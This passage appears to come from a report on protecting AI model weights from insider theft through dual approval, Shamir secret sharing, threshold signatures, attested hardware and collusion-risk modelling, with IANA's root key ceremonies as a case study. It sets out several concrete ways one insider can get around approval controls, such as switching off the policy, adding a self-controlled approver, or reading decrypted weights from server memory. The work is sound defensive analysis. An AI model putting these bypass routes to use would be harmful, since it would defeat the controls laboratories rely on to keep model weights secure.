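floor = min(*f*₁, *f*₂, …, *f*ₖ)

The ordinary route needs a requester and an approver, so it contributes a two. An administrator may have others that need only one person.

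The simplest way around mandatory dual approval is to switch it off. The SLSA threat analysis gives the example of a GitHub administrator who removes the protection from a branch, adds a change and then restores the protection to hide what he did. He may not even need to remove it, because GitHub does not apply a branch's protections to the project's administrators by default, though a project can choose to include them. In a laboratory, an administrator could likewise edit the policy so that copying weights requires no approval, copy them and change the policy back.

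Someone who can edit the list of approvers can get around dual approval without changing the policy. She adds a second account that she controls, files a request from her own account and approves it from the other. An administrator who can reset passwords and register new hardware keys can instead take over a real approver's account. The log would then show a request and an approval by two different people, so the takeover is harder to spot than a change to the policy.

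Someone who controls the server that enforces the rule can bypass it without either trick, by replacing the program with one that accepts a missing approval or by reading the files directly from the disk.

A mandatory rule with these gaps is still an improvement on an advisory one. Suppose a laboratory has 200 researchers who need the weights and six administrators who run the approval system. Any of the 206 people can copy the weights alone under an advisory rule, but only the six administrators can under mandatory dual approval, and the laboratory can watch six people much more closely than 206. The collusion floor for the laboratory as a whole is still one, because any administrator can copy the weights without help.

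The repair is to put changes to the rule under the rule. An administrator who wants to edit the policy has to file a request, and a second administrator has to approve that exact edit before it takes effect. The same must apply to every other route:

| Route to the weights | People needed before the repair | Repair | People needed after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| File a request and get it approved | 2 | None | 2 |
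| Switch off or weaken the policy | 1 | Two people approve every policy change, with no exemption for administrators | 2 |
| Add a false approver or take over a real one's account | 1 | Two people approve changes to the approver list, password resets and new hardware keys | 2 |
| Replace the enforcing program | 1 | The server runs only code that two people have reviewed, and nobody can log in to it alone | 2 |
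| Take the disk | 1 | Two people must enter the server room together, and the racks stay locked | 2 |

Changing the two-approval requirement must also take two approvals. If one administrator can change the rule that governs policy changes, he can remove it and then edit the policy alone. The number of people needed to bypass the control is the smallest number that any route requires, so if four routes require two people and a forgotten fifth requires only one, one person can still act alone.

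A log can help reveal a way around dual approval that the laboratory has missed. SLSA requires a record of whether each protection stayed in force continuously, so an administrator who switches one off for five minutes leaves a visible gap in the record. A team separate from the administrators should keep the log, because the Center for Threat-Informed Defense describes separating access control from auditing. However, the log is reviewed after the act, which is too late if someone has already copied the weights.

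The approval system also runs on other systems, each with its own administrators. SLSA gives the example of an employee of a code-hosting company who uses an internal tool to change a customer's project, bypassing every rule the customer has set. A laboratory that stores its weights with a cloud provider has the same problem and cannot fix it by changing its own policy. It can ask the provider to require two people for changes to the underlying infrastructure, but it must trust the provider to do so. Encrypting the weights would make a stolen disk unreadable without the key, but if the approval server holds that key, anyone who gains control of the server can still decrypt the weights alone.

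## Cryptographic m-of-n control: the action needs several people's keys

Cryptographic m-of-n control removes the decryption key from the approval server. The laboratory divides the key among n people, any m of whom can together decrypt the weights, and keeps no complete copy that an administrator could steal.

Cutting the key into pieces would be a poor way to share it. If two people each hold half of a typical 256-bit key, each already knows 128 of the bits, and if either loses their half, nobody can decrypt anything.

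### Shamir's secret sharing

Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) begins with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock their papers in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, for every group of five there must be a lock that none of them can open but each of the other six can. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

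Shamir's own method uses a curve, which in the simplest case, m = 2, is a straight line. The laboratory picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number and gives each holder a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and see where it crosses the axis. One holder cannot, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

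For a larger m, the laboratory uses a polynomial of degree m − 1:

q(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₘ₋₁xᵐ⁻¹

Here *s* is the secret and the other coefficients are random. Holder 1 receives q(1), holder 2 receives q(2), and so on. Just as two points determine a line, m points determine a polynomial of degree m − 1, so any m holders can work out the formula and recover *s*, which is q(0).

With ordinary numbers, a share might still reveal something about the secret. For example, if the line can only slope upwards, a holder whose point is at height 13 knows that the secret is at most 13. Shamir therefore used arithmetic modulo a prime number *p*, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by *p*. The prime must be larger than both the secret and the number of holders.

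Suppose the rule is 2-of-3, the prime is 17, the secret is 5 and the random slope is 8. The line is q(x) = 5 + 8x, and the three holders receive these shares:

| Holder | Calculation | Share (modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Ana | 5 + 8 × 1 = 13 | 13 |
| 2, Ben | 5 + 8 × 2 = 21 | 4 |
| 3, Carla | 5 + 8 × 3 = 29 | 12 |

Ana and Carla can recover the secret without Ben. Between x = 1 and x = 3 the line goes from 13 to 12, so twice the slope is −1, which is 16 modulo 17. The slope is therefore 8, and one step back from Ana's point gives 13 − 8 = 5. Ben and Carla get the same answer, because their points are one step apart, so the slope is 12 − 4 = 8, and two steps back from Ben's point gives 4 − 16 = −12, which is 5 modulo 17.

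On her own, Ana knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 13 modulo 17. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 13; if it were 1, the slope would be 12; and so on, up to a secret of 16 with a slope of 14. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the laboratory chose the slope at random, so her share leaves all 17 equally likely.

The same argument works for any m. Given m − 1 shares, exactly one polynomial fits them together with each candidate secret, and all these polynomials are equally likely. A thief with m − 1 shares therefore can't narrow down the secret, however much computing power they have. This is true whether the secret has 17 possible values or, like a real key, far more. Most encryption, by contrast, would fail if someone found a fast enough way to solve a particular mathematical problem.

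The laboratory can also issue new shares of the same secret by choosing new random coefficients. A thief then cannot combine a share stolen before the change with one stolen after it. But old shares still work with each other, so a researcher who leaves with a copy of her old share is harmless only if fewer than m old shares survive, counting hers.

One person can hold several shares, so a threshold of m shares does not always require m people. Shamir suggested that a company could give its president three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one. With a threshold of three, the president could act alone, so misuse would require no collusion.

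### Where the key becomes whole

Holders must rebuild a key on some machine, and whoever controls that machine then has the key. Shamir's example was a company that signs its cheques digitally. A device reads cards from three executives, rebuilds the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The device stores no secret between uses, so inspecting it then reveals nothing. But someone who can alter it can make it keep a copy of the key the next time three honest executives sign a cheque, and can sign alone from then on. The person who first created and divided the key could also have kept a copy.

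Threshold signatures let a group sign without rebuilding the private key. A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Each holder can do part of this computation separately. In the example, multiplying Ana's share by 10 and Carla's by 8 and adding the results gives 226, which is 5 modulo 17. The multipliers depend only on which holders take part, so neither Ana nor Carla needs to see the other's share.

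FROST applies this idea to a common type of signature. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, also known as RFC 9591, specify two rounds. In the first, each signer generates secret random numbers and publishes commitments, values that fix those numbers without revealing them. In the second, each signer receives the message and everyone's commitments, and returns a partial signature. In simplified form, holder *i* returns

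zᵢ = rᵢ + c × λᵢ × sᵢ

where *sᵢ* is the holder's share, λᵢ is the multiplier (10 for Ana, 8 for Carla), *c* is a number computed from the message, the public key and the commitments, and *rᵢ* comes from the holder's random numbers and hides the share. A coordinator adds the partial signatures. The weighted shares add up to the private key *s*, so the total is the sum of the random parts plus *c* × *s*, which is what a single signer with the whole key would have produced. Signers must never use the same random numbers twice, because comparing the two results could expose their shares.

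The holders can generate the key jointly, so that nobody ever has all of it, or a trusted dealer can generate it and hand out shares, in which case the dealer has known the whole key. Connolly and colleagues leave this choice to the user. Their protocol needs every signer chosen for a run to cooperate. A signer who sends a malformed partial signature can ruin the run, but the coordinator can identify that signer and start again with someone else.

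A simpler arrangement gives each person an ordinary key. A verifier, the program that decides whether to act, counts the valid signatures from people on its list and proceeds if there are at least m. No dealer knows all the keys, and the signatures show who approved, which a FROST signature does not. However, anyone who can alter the verifier's list or threshold can defeat the rule. Some cryptocurrency wallets work this way, and thieves have emptied several of them.

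Organisations can also keep the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer that uses keys without releasing them. The module acts only after m of n people have logged in, usually with smart cards. This resembles mandatory dual approval more than secret sharing, because the module always holds the whole key and its software checks that enough people have logged in. An insider who cannot gather m cards has to defeat that software or the module's casing, which is much harder than editing a policy on an ordinary server.

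NIST does not yet have a standard for threshold cryptography. It published its final call for threshold schemes on 20 January 2026. Teams present a preview, then submit a package with a specification, working code and test results. NIST (2026) lists 60 previews from three rounds, the last of which ended on 13 October. They include FROST and three schemes that let a group produce signatures in ML-DSA, a NIST standard designed to withstand quantum computers. NIST originally planned to receive packages in October but postponed setting the deadlines until after the third round (Brandao, 2026, *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop*). Public analysis and a report will follow, and the report may recommend further steps (Brandao and Peralta, 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*). A laboratory that wants threshold signatures now can use FROST, but its specification, RFC 9591, is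 an informational document and not a standard.

### The keys to the internet's root

The Domain Name System, which turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use, relies on an unusually well-documented m-of-n arrangement. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures that let a computer check that an address is genuine. The chain of signatures starts from one key, the root key signing key, and someone who stole it could forge records at the top of the system. IANA, part of the internet coordinating body ICANN, keeps the key in hardware modules in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia.

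Each site has seven crypto officers, all from different countries, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of them to activate a module and to stay while it is active. Officers cannot be affiliated with ICANN, PTI (the ICANN subsidiary that operates the key) or Verisign (which maintains the root zone).

An officer takes home only a metal key. The key opens a deposit box, kept in a safe at the site, that holds the officer's smart card between ceremonies (RIPE NCC, 2020). The box also needs a second key from the ceremony administrator, according to a reply that Kisteleki (2020) quotes in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*. Another safe contains the module, and two designated people must open the room together. Three dishonest officers would therefore need help from staff. IANA's public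 policy gives the PIN for every officer's card, 11223344, so the protection comes from the locks and the witnesses.

IANA usually holds four ceremonies a year, each to sign the working keys for a three-month period. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) took place in Culpeper on 12 November. The organisers scheduled four and a half hours for it, streamed it online and reserved the next day in case something went wrong.

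Another seven people hold recovery shares, created with Shamir's scheme. If the modules fail, any five of these shares can rebuild the key that protects the backups. Each holder must prove every year that they still have their share. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025) also requires background checks on officers and share holders at least every five years, as far as national law allows. It warns that neglecting personnel security would jeopardise multi-person control.

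### When the key holders cannot come

If too few officers can attend, IANA first tries to change the date. If the current signatures are about to expire, the officers can courier their metal keys in tamper-evident packaging, or staff can drill open the deposit boxes on camera, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025). If neither site is accessible, staff can generate a temporary key elsewhere.

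Staff with a drill therefore do not need the officers' consent. The three-of-seven rule makes secret use of the key difficult, but it cannot prevent open use by the people who run the building. Davies (2020), in *Root KSK Management in 2020*, explained that IANA designs mainly against undetected access, because it can replace the key if it discovers a theft. It has just replaced the key for other reasons, and the new one began signing on 11 October 2026. IANA plans to revoke the old one in January 2027, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. An AI laboratory can replace a key too, but a new key does not protect weights that someone has already decrypted and copied, so evidence of an override is much less useful to the laboratory.

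In 2020 IANA had to use its contingency plans twice. On 11 February, the day before a ceremony, a lock failed and one of the safes would not open. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days while the organisers worried that the officers would have to fly home before he finished. The ceremony took place four days late.

Then the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling. Davies called spreading them around the world to prevent collusion "basically your worst enemy" in recovering from such an event. For the April ceremony, four of the seven officers sent their credentials to four substitutes in Los Angeles. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that each substitute was a different member of its staff. Only seven people entered the facility, and the officers took part by video and could object.

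Activating the module still took three people's credentials, but the substitutes all had the same employer, which the normal rule forbids. Myasoedov (2020), replying to the proposal on a mailing list, warned that using the credentials without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement. To need such exceptions less often, IANA signed nine months of keys at once and released the signatures three months at a time. It had to guard the signatures made in advance, but it did not need another ceremony that year.

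### Misuse and blocking

Any m holders can misuse a key, and a large enough group can prevent anyone from using it. If *b* holders refuse to take part or lose their shares, n − b remain. They cannot act if n − b is less than m, so the smallest number who can block the key is

b = n − m + 1

If at least m of the n holders must cooperate to use the key, and at least b must refuse to block it, then m + b = n + 1. With a fixed number of holders, each additional accomplice a thief needs means one fewer for someone who wants to block the key. The organisation can raise both m and b only by appointing more holders.

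| Rule | Holders needed to misuse the key | Holders needed to block it | Shares the organisation can afford to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3-of-7 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Two-of-two is the most literal version of a two-person rule, but either person can extort the organisation by withholding their key, and if one dies, the other cannot act alone. Adding a third keyholder and requiring any two of the three keys solves both problems, and theft still requires two people. Under 2-of-3, Terry Childs could not have shut San Francisco's government out of its own network, because two colleagues could have acted without him.

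A 3-of-5 scheme resists both misuse and blocking better than a 2-of-3 scheme, but it requires appointing two more holders and gathering one more person each time. Both follow the balanced pattern that Shamir recommended, in which n = 2m − 1. The organisation can lose m − 1 shares and still recover the key from the rest, and a thief who obtains m − 1 shares learns nothing about the key.

Moving from 3-of-5 to 5-of-7 adds two holders but only makes misuse harder. Three people can still block the key, and five now have to take part every time. IANA uses 5-of-7 for recovery, which it needs only after a serious failure, and 3-of-7 for the ceremonies, which happen every three months and depend on people flying in from other continents. IANA's *KSK Emergency Rollover Plan* classifies a lost or stolen root key as "high" and a shortage of officers as only "medium".

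A shortage of holders could be much worse for an AI laboratory. If the only copy of a model is encrypted and the laboratory permanently loses n − m + 1 shares, it loses the model. Keeping a spare copy of the whole key in a safe would let anyone who can open the safe alone decrypt the weights alone. A yearly check like IANA's is a better precaution, because the laboratory would discover a missing share while enough others remained to issue a new set.

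### What the quorum controls in an AI laboratory

Suppose a researcher wants to run a model on a new cluster. If the weights are encrypted, she can copy the file there without anyone's approval, because the file is useless without the key. The laboratory needs a quorum, any m of the n holders, only when it releases the key to the new cluster. Encryption also makes it far less serious if someone sends the file to the wrong place.

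A quorum can also sign a model. The laboratory could set its servers to load only weights signed by three of five keyholders. A lone insider who replaced the model with a sabotaged version could not get those servers to run it. The signature would not keep the weights secret, and a thief could run an unsigned copy on his own machines.

The main limit is that a model has to be decrypted to run, because its chips use the actual weights to compute every word. Once a quorum has released the key to a server, that server may run for months. During that time, an administrator who can read its memory can copy the weights without asking any of the key holders, so one person can again act alone.

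More advanced cryptography does not remove this limit in practice. A group can decrypt a file jointly without rebuilding the key, but the result is still a decrypted file. Fully homomorphic encryption, which several of the NIST previews cover, can compute on encrypted numbers, but it is far slower than ordinary computation. Asking the holders more often would not work either, because a company running a model on thousands of machines cannot assemble three people every time a machine restarts.

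### Releasing the key to attested hardware

Laboratories can narrow the gap with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that isolates a computation from the rest of the machine. It also offers remote attestation, which lets the chip prove to another computer which program it is running. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), support in graphics processors, the chips that run most large models, has made the technique practical for AI.

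The laboratory first decides which program may handle the weights, and a quorum signs that program's hash. When a server starts, its processor computes the hash of the program it has loaded and signs it with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. A key-release service checks this signature and compares the hash with the approved one. If they match, the service sends the decryption key in a form only the protected area can read. The program then decrypts the weights inside that area, and the processor encrypts whatever it writes to memory, so an administrator who reads the memory from outside sees only encrypted data.

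The holders now approve a program once instead of approving every start, so servers can restart at night without waking anybody. But the key-release service can obtain the key, so a single administrator who controls the service could take the weights. The service needs protection too. It could run in attested hardware and accept changes to the approved list only from a quorum.

Microsoft's Azure cloud runs language models in protected virtual machines and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model and its surrounding software, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) describes a design for small devices where an attacker can easily get the encrypted model, but only the protected area can read the hardware key needed to decrypt it. The design also detects changes to the encrypted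 file, because an attacker could otherwise flip individual bits, watch how the model's answers changed and perhaps reconstruct the weights.

The approved program remains a weak point, because attestation proves which program is running, not that it is safe. Suppose changing the list of approved programs requires three of five key holders to sign, but changing the laboratory's code requires only an author and a reviewer. If the key holders sign whatever version the engineers send them, two colluding engineers can add a function that sends the weights to an outside address, even though the scheme is meant to require at least three people.

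Limiting what can leave the protected area slows theft of the model's weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists restricted input and output channels among the main elements of confidential computing for AI, along with attestation and memory encryption. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days to leave, compared with about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit link. Some output must still be allowed because the model has to send answers to users, and a competitor with enough of those answers can train an imitation without access to the weights.

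The laboratory also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, because anyone who obtained a chip's built-in signing key could make an ordinary computer look like protected hardware and request the weights' key from the service. If the laboratory uses a cloud service, it has to trust the cloud operator too, since confidential computing products are typically collaborations between the chip maker and the operator. Someone who can remove a server and work on its chips directly may also be able to extract secrets that no administrator could reach over the network.

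This control is harder to apply to research than to the servers that run the model for customers. A customer-facing program may stay the same for weeks, but researchers change their code many times a day, and every change produces a new hash for the key holders to approve. A laboratory might therefore exempt its research cluster and leave the weights decrypted there. An administrator of that cluster could then copy the model without anyone else's help, even if five of seven holders had to approve use of the key for the customer-facing servers.

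## How likely it is that enough insiders will collude

Two willing insiders are rarer than one, but how much rarer depends largely on whether people turn against their employer independently or together. The probability is easiest to calculate if they do so independently.

Suppose that N people can both request and approve copies, and that each is willing to betray the laboratory in a given year with probability *p*, whatever the others do. The chance that exactly *j* of them are willing is

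P(j) = C(N, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʲ

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* people out of N. To find the chance that at least *k* are willing, add up P(0) to P(k − 1) and subtract the total from one.

If N = 200 and *p* = 0.001, each of 200 people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning in a year. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. The chance that at least one person is willing is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18.1%. The chance of at least two is 1.75%, and of at least three, 0.11%. Requiring a second person therefore cuts the risk about tenfold, and requiring a third cuts it about another fifteenfold.

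The benefit shrinks quickly if insiders turn more often. With *p* = 0.005, the chance of at least one willing person is 63% and of at least two is 26%, so requiring a second person cuts the risk by less than two-thirds.

Enlarging the pool of approvers has a similar effect, because it adds possible pairs. Two hundred people form 19,900 pairs and 400 people form 79,800, so doubling the staff with access raises the chance of two willing insiders from 1.75% to 6.1%. A laboratory can greatly reduce this chance by limiting who may approve. If only 10 of the 200 can, the chance falls to 0.18%, because a theft needs a willing approver and one other willing person. With 20 approvers it is 0.34%. Appointing an eleventh approver to shorten the queue also creates about 190 new pairs who could steal the weights.

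For a small group of key holders, the model gives an implausibly low risk. If any three of five holders can release the key, the chance that three are willing is about 10 × 0.001³, or one in 100 million a year. This calculation treats the holders' decisions as independent, but colleagues know each other, and the same events and people influence them.

### Why betrayals come in groups

A round of layoffs can give a whole team the same grievance, and the same fear of losing their jobs, at once. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, collects cases of people defrauding the organisations they work for. In its report *Occupational Fraud 2026*, 12% of perpetrators had feared losing their jobs before or during the fraud, and 11% had been denied a raise or promotion. The report does not compare perpetrators with honest employees, so these figures do not prove that such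 pressures cause fraud.

Suppose each person at the laboratory has a 1% chance of turning in one bad year out of ten, and no chance in the other nine. The average is still one in a thousand per year. Averaged over the decade, the yearly chance that at least one person is willing falls by half, because the willing people all appear in the same year. But the chance that at least three are willing rises almost thirtyfold, from 0.11% to 3.2%.

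Friendships between employees also make collusion more likely. Suppose the 200 employees form 100 pairs of close friends, and that if one friend is willing, the other is willing with a probability of 10% instead of 0.1%. The expected number of willing pairs among friends is 100 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.01. The expected number among the other 19,800 pairs is about 0.02, so the pairs of friends add about half as much risk as all the rest combined.

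An outside recruiter may be the most serious source of correlation. A foreign intelligence service that learns that access to the weights requires two approvals will presumably try to recruit two people. Martin and Mercer argue that insiders can do the most harm when a capable outside actor, such as a hostile state, recruits and directs them. They also note that most known insiders turned after joining, so checks at hiring would not have found a plan to betray the employer.

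Let *q* be the chance that, in a given year, someone recruits a whole group large enough to defeat the rule. The total risk is then

q + (1 − q) × (the independent estimate)

and it can never fall below *q*, however many approvals the laboratory requires of people whom the recruiter has already won over. The table uses *q* = 1% and assumes that the recruiter wins over at least as many people as the rule requires.

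| Willing people needed | Everyone turns independently | Same average, but all in one bad year in ten | Independent, plus a 1% chance of joint recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 8.7% | 19% |
| 2 | 1.75% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.11% | 3.2% | 1.1% |

If five people must collude, the estimated risk is about 0.0002% assuming they act independently, but it stays at 1% if a recruiter can win over all five together. A laboratory facing such a recruiter gains little by adding a fourth or fifth approver from the same team, and more by choosing approvers who are unlikely to share a recruiter, a grievance or a friendship. IANA spreads its crypto officers across countries for the same reason.

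### How often insiders act together

The latest ACFE report covers 2,402 frauds that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. About half involved more than one perpetrator:

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

These figures fit poorly with the idea that each person turns independently. In the 200-person example, exactly two willing people would be about 14 times as likely as three or more, but in the fraud data, groups of three or more are more common than pairs. The comparison is rough because the cases come from organisations of every size, but the pattern looks more like recruitment into groups than coincidence.

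A laboratory cannot infer from the share of collusive frauds how often two of its employees would collude, though. ACFE counts outsiders as perpetrators, and 48% of the accomplices were other employees, 29% were vendors and 11% were customers. A fraud by an employee and a vendor has two perpetrators but only one insider, so a two-person rule inside the company might well have stopped it. Corruption, which featured in 45% of the cases, also usually involves two people, because one pays the bribe and the other takes it.

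ACFE suggests that groups steal more partly because they can get around controls that would stop one person. Groups may also steal more because large thefts need more people, or because only a large sum is worth sharing. The data cannot separate these explanations.

CERT, the insider-threat centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has found much less collusion between insiders. In its collection of about 1,100 malicious insiders in the United States, 11.5% colluded with at least one other insider and 21.3% with at least one outsider, according to *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019). Both figures include the 6% who did both. Outsiders had recruited or induced 14% of the insiders.

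About 27% of CERT's insiders had an accomplice of any kind, still well below ACFE's 49%. Several differences between the two collections could explain the gap. CERT counts people, while ACFE counts cases. For about one insider in nine, CERT could not establish whether there was an accomplice, and its cases come mostly from federal criminal courts.

Collusion also varies with the crime. Slides from the Software Engineering Institute (2011) report no collusion or outside recruitment in sabotage of computer systems, which was typically the work of technically skilled former employees. Theft of model weights is more like theft of intellectual property. In an excerpt from *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats* on InformIT, intellectual property cases split about evenly between "entitled independents", who took information mainly alone for a new job or a business of their own, and "ambitious leaders",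 who recruited insiders for some larger purpose. Some of these leaders worked outside the organisation, so fewer than half of the thefts involved two insiders.

All these rates come from organisations where many of the thieves could act alone, and a thief who needs no accomplice has little reason to look for one. When a laboratory introduces a two-person rule, some people who would have stolen alone will give up, while others will start recruiting. The share of past thefts that involved two insiders is therefore a poor forecast of the share under the new rule, and is probably too low.

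### Why detected fraud is a poor guide to stolen secrets

Fraud leaves money missing, so somebody may eventually notice, though the typical case in the ACFE data lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. Copying model weights leaves the originals on the laboratory's disk, so nothing is missing. A fraudster also often has to steal repeatedly, which gives colleagues many chances to notice, whereas a thief needs to copy the weights only once.

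If investigators catch groups and lone thieves at different rates, the share of detected thefts committed by groups will differ from the true share. Suppose 20 of every 100 detected thefts of secrets involved several insiders. If investigators catch half of the lone thieves but only a quarter of the groups, there were 160 lone thefts and 80 group thefts, so groups committed a third of the total. Groups may instead be easier to catch, because more people can talk. If investigators catch half of the groups but only a quarter of the lone thieves, groups committed only 11% of the thefts. Nobody knows which of these cases is closer to the truth for thefts of model weights.

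Court records leave out more cases. In the ACFE data, 46% of the victims did not refer the fraud to law enforcement, and 35% of those cited fear of bad publicity. An AI laboratory that discovered a leak might also fear bad publicity, and a case it kept quiet would never enter a collection like CERT's.

### The risk of asking

Even if enough insiders are willing to collude, they still have to find each other. A researcher who wants to steal the weights cannot tell by looking which of her colleagues would help, and if she asks the wrong one, he may report her.

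Suppose that each colleague she approaches agrees with probability *a*, reports her with probability *r*, and otherwise refuses but keeps quiet. A report ends the plot. After a quiet refusal she can try somebody else, which puts her back where she started. Her chance S of finding one accomplice therefore satisfies

S = a + (1 − a − r) × S

and so S = a / (a + r). If the rule has a collusion floor of *k*, she needs k − 1 accomplices, and her chance of recruiting them all is

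(a / (a + r))ᵏ⁻¹

An insider who needs accomplices might ask colleagues one at a time until she has enough or someone reports her. If 10% of colleagues would agree and 30% would report her, she has a 25% chance of succeeding when she needs one accomplice. Each additional accomplice divides that chance by four, so it falls to about 6% when she needs two and 0.4% when she needs four, as she would under a five-person rule.

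The protection is much weaker against someone who judges people well. If she approaches only colleagues she has known for years, perhaps 60% would agree and 10% would report her. She would then find one accomplice 86% of the time and four accomplices 54% of the time. In the model, she also never runs out of people to ask, and her earlier approaches do not make anyone suspicious. Even a colleague who quietly refuses becomes a witness who may speak up after the theft.

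Some evidence suggests that colleagues do report fraud. Tips exposed 43% of the detected frauds that ACFE studied, and 55% of tips came from employees, so employees' tips exposed roughly a quarter of these frauds. Most of these employees had probably noticed something, though, and it is unclear how many had refused an invitation to join. The data do not show what share of people report a friend who asks them to take part in a crime, which is the rate that matters here.

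An outside recruiter has less to fear from a refusal. He may be in another country, and he can approach each insider separately, so a recruit who changes his mind may be unable to name the others. But if even one insider reports the approach, the laboratory learns that somebody is trying to recruit its staff and can suspend copying or change the approvers.

### Who chooses the approver

A laboratory can make it harder to recruit an accomplice, without requiring more approvals, by controlling who the second person is. For example, a researcher who has decided to steal the weights might have one close friend among 20 eligible approvers. As before, the friend has a 10% chance of being willing to help, and each of the others has a 0.1% chance.

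If she can choose her approver, she will choose the friend, and her chance of finding a willing one is 10%. If the system assigns one of the 20 at random, the chance is (10% + 19 × 0.1%) / 20, or about 0.6%. If the approver must come from another team where she has no friends, it is 0.1%. On these assumptions, random assignment reduces the risk by a factor of about 17, and the cross-team rule by a factor of 100.

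The cross-team figure makes the rule look somewhat more effective than it is, because an approver from another team may not recognise a suspicious request. The best approver is probably someone who understands the infrastructure but does not share the requester's manager or socialise with her, and a small laboratory may not have many such people. A company-wide layoff can also affect both teams, and a patient recruiter can approach people in both.

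An insider can get around random assignment of approvers by refiling a request until it reaches a friend who has agreed to help, cancelling it each time before any other approver reads it. If each attempt has a one-in-20 chance of reaching the friend, she is more likely than not to succeed within 14 attempts. The system should keep a resubmitted request with its original approver, and log reviewers should treat a run of cancelled requests as a warning.

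Random assignment also makes a recruiter's job harder, because he must recruit 10 of the 20 approvers to have an even chance of controlling the approval of any one request. A fixed group of key holders lacks this advantage. Under a 3-of-5 scheme, the recruiter can spend years on the same five people and needs only three of them.

### Paying the second person to report

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) studies a similar problem in a firm with an owner, a production engineer and a worker. The worker makes parts, and the engineer tests a sample and tells the owner how many are faulty. If the owner can see every payment between the other two, a fixed salary is enough to keep the engineer honest, because he gains nothing by lying.

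The result changes if the worker can secretly repay the engineer. If the owner pays less for faulty parts, the two can hide the faults and share the extra money. In the extreme case, the owner sees only that the parts have arrived, so the engineer's reports are worthless and there is no point in hiring him. An approver is in a similar position if the laboratory pays him a fixed salary, cannot see what the researcher offers him, and has no other sign that the weights have gone.

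Tirole expects most of the hidden payments to take forms other than money. He cites studies of French public enterprises by the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen usually sided with their workers and that managers had trouble getting reliable information from them. He also argues that long relationships make such arrangements easier to enforce, since each side can return a favour later. This helps explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. It also supports NIST's advice to rotate the people who approve requests.

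The researcher can also pay the approver before there is anything to hide. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to a supervisor who takes a payment in advance and stops monitoring. An approver paid in this way need not know which request is the theft, but he still counts towards the collusion floor because he knows he is helping someone evade the rule.

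The natural remedy is to pay an approver more for reporting a bribe than the researcher can offer him for silence. The earlier deterrence example shows how much that might take. An insider there lost *L* = $2 million if caught, and the chance of being caught, here called *d*, was one half. If a buyer pays a total of G for the weights, a theft by *k* people pays only if

G > k × d × L

so one thief needs an offer of more than $1 million and two need more than $2 million between them. A second person raises the price of the theft even if everyone in the laboratory is corruptible.

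If the laboratory offers a reward R for reporting a plot, the approver gives up R by keeping quiet, so a theft by two people pays only if G is greater than 2dL + R. With an offer of $3.5 million, a reward of just over $1.5 million would be enough to make the theft unprofitable.

The laboratory cannot raise the reward without limit, because two colleagues could stage a plot to collect it. The researcher pretends to offer a bribe, the approver reports her, and they divide the money. She loses $2 million by being caught, so the fraud pays if the reward is more than $2 million. A reward capped at that amount can deter two insiders from accepting offers of up to about $4 million. The laboratory could pay more if it could reliably tell a real plot from a staged one, for example by tracing the bribe to an outside buyer. Otherwise, a buyer who offers $10 million can outbid the laboratory.

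## How a rule can fail with fewer conspirators than it claims

A buyer who wants the weights may need fewer willing insiders than the rule requires, so he may not have to outbid anyone. The estimates of collusion above assumed that the stated floor holds, so that under a three-person rule a thief has to find two accomplices. In practice the effective floor may be lower, because the thief may be able to produce some of the approvals herself, or get them from colleagues who do not know what they are approving.

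The best-documented failures are robberies and hacks by outsiders, because victims of insiders often keep quiet. These cases are still relevant because an insider with the same access could have done the same thing.

### Forcing the people who hold the keys

At about 6:30 a.m. on 26 November 1983, six armed, masked men entered a Brink's-Mat warehouse near London's Heathrow Airport. Two guards held the keys to its vault, and each knew part of the combination. According to Pedersen, the robbers poured flammable liquid over both guards and threatened them until they gave in. The gang left with three tons of gold and two boxes of diamonds.

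An employee who pretended to be a victim had given the robbers a key to the front door, details of the alarm system and the identities of the two guards. On a strict count, three employees knowingly took part, more than the vault required, but only one did so willingly.

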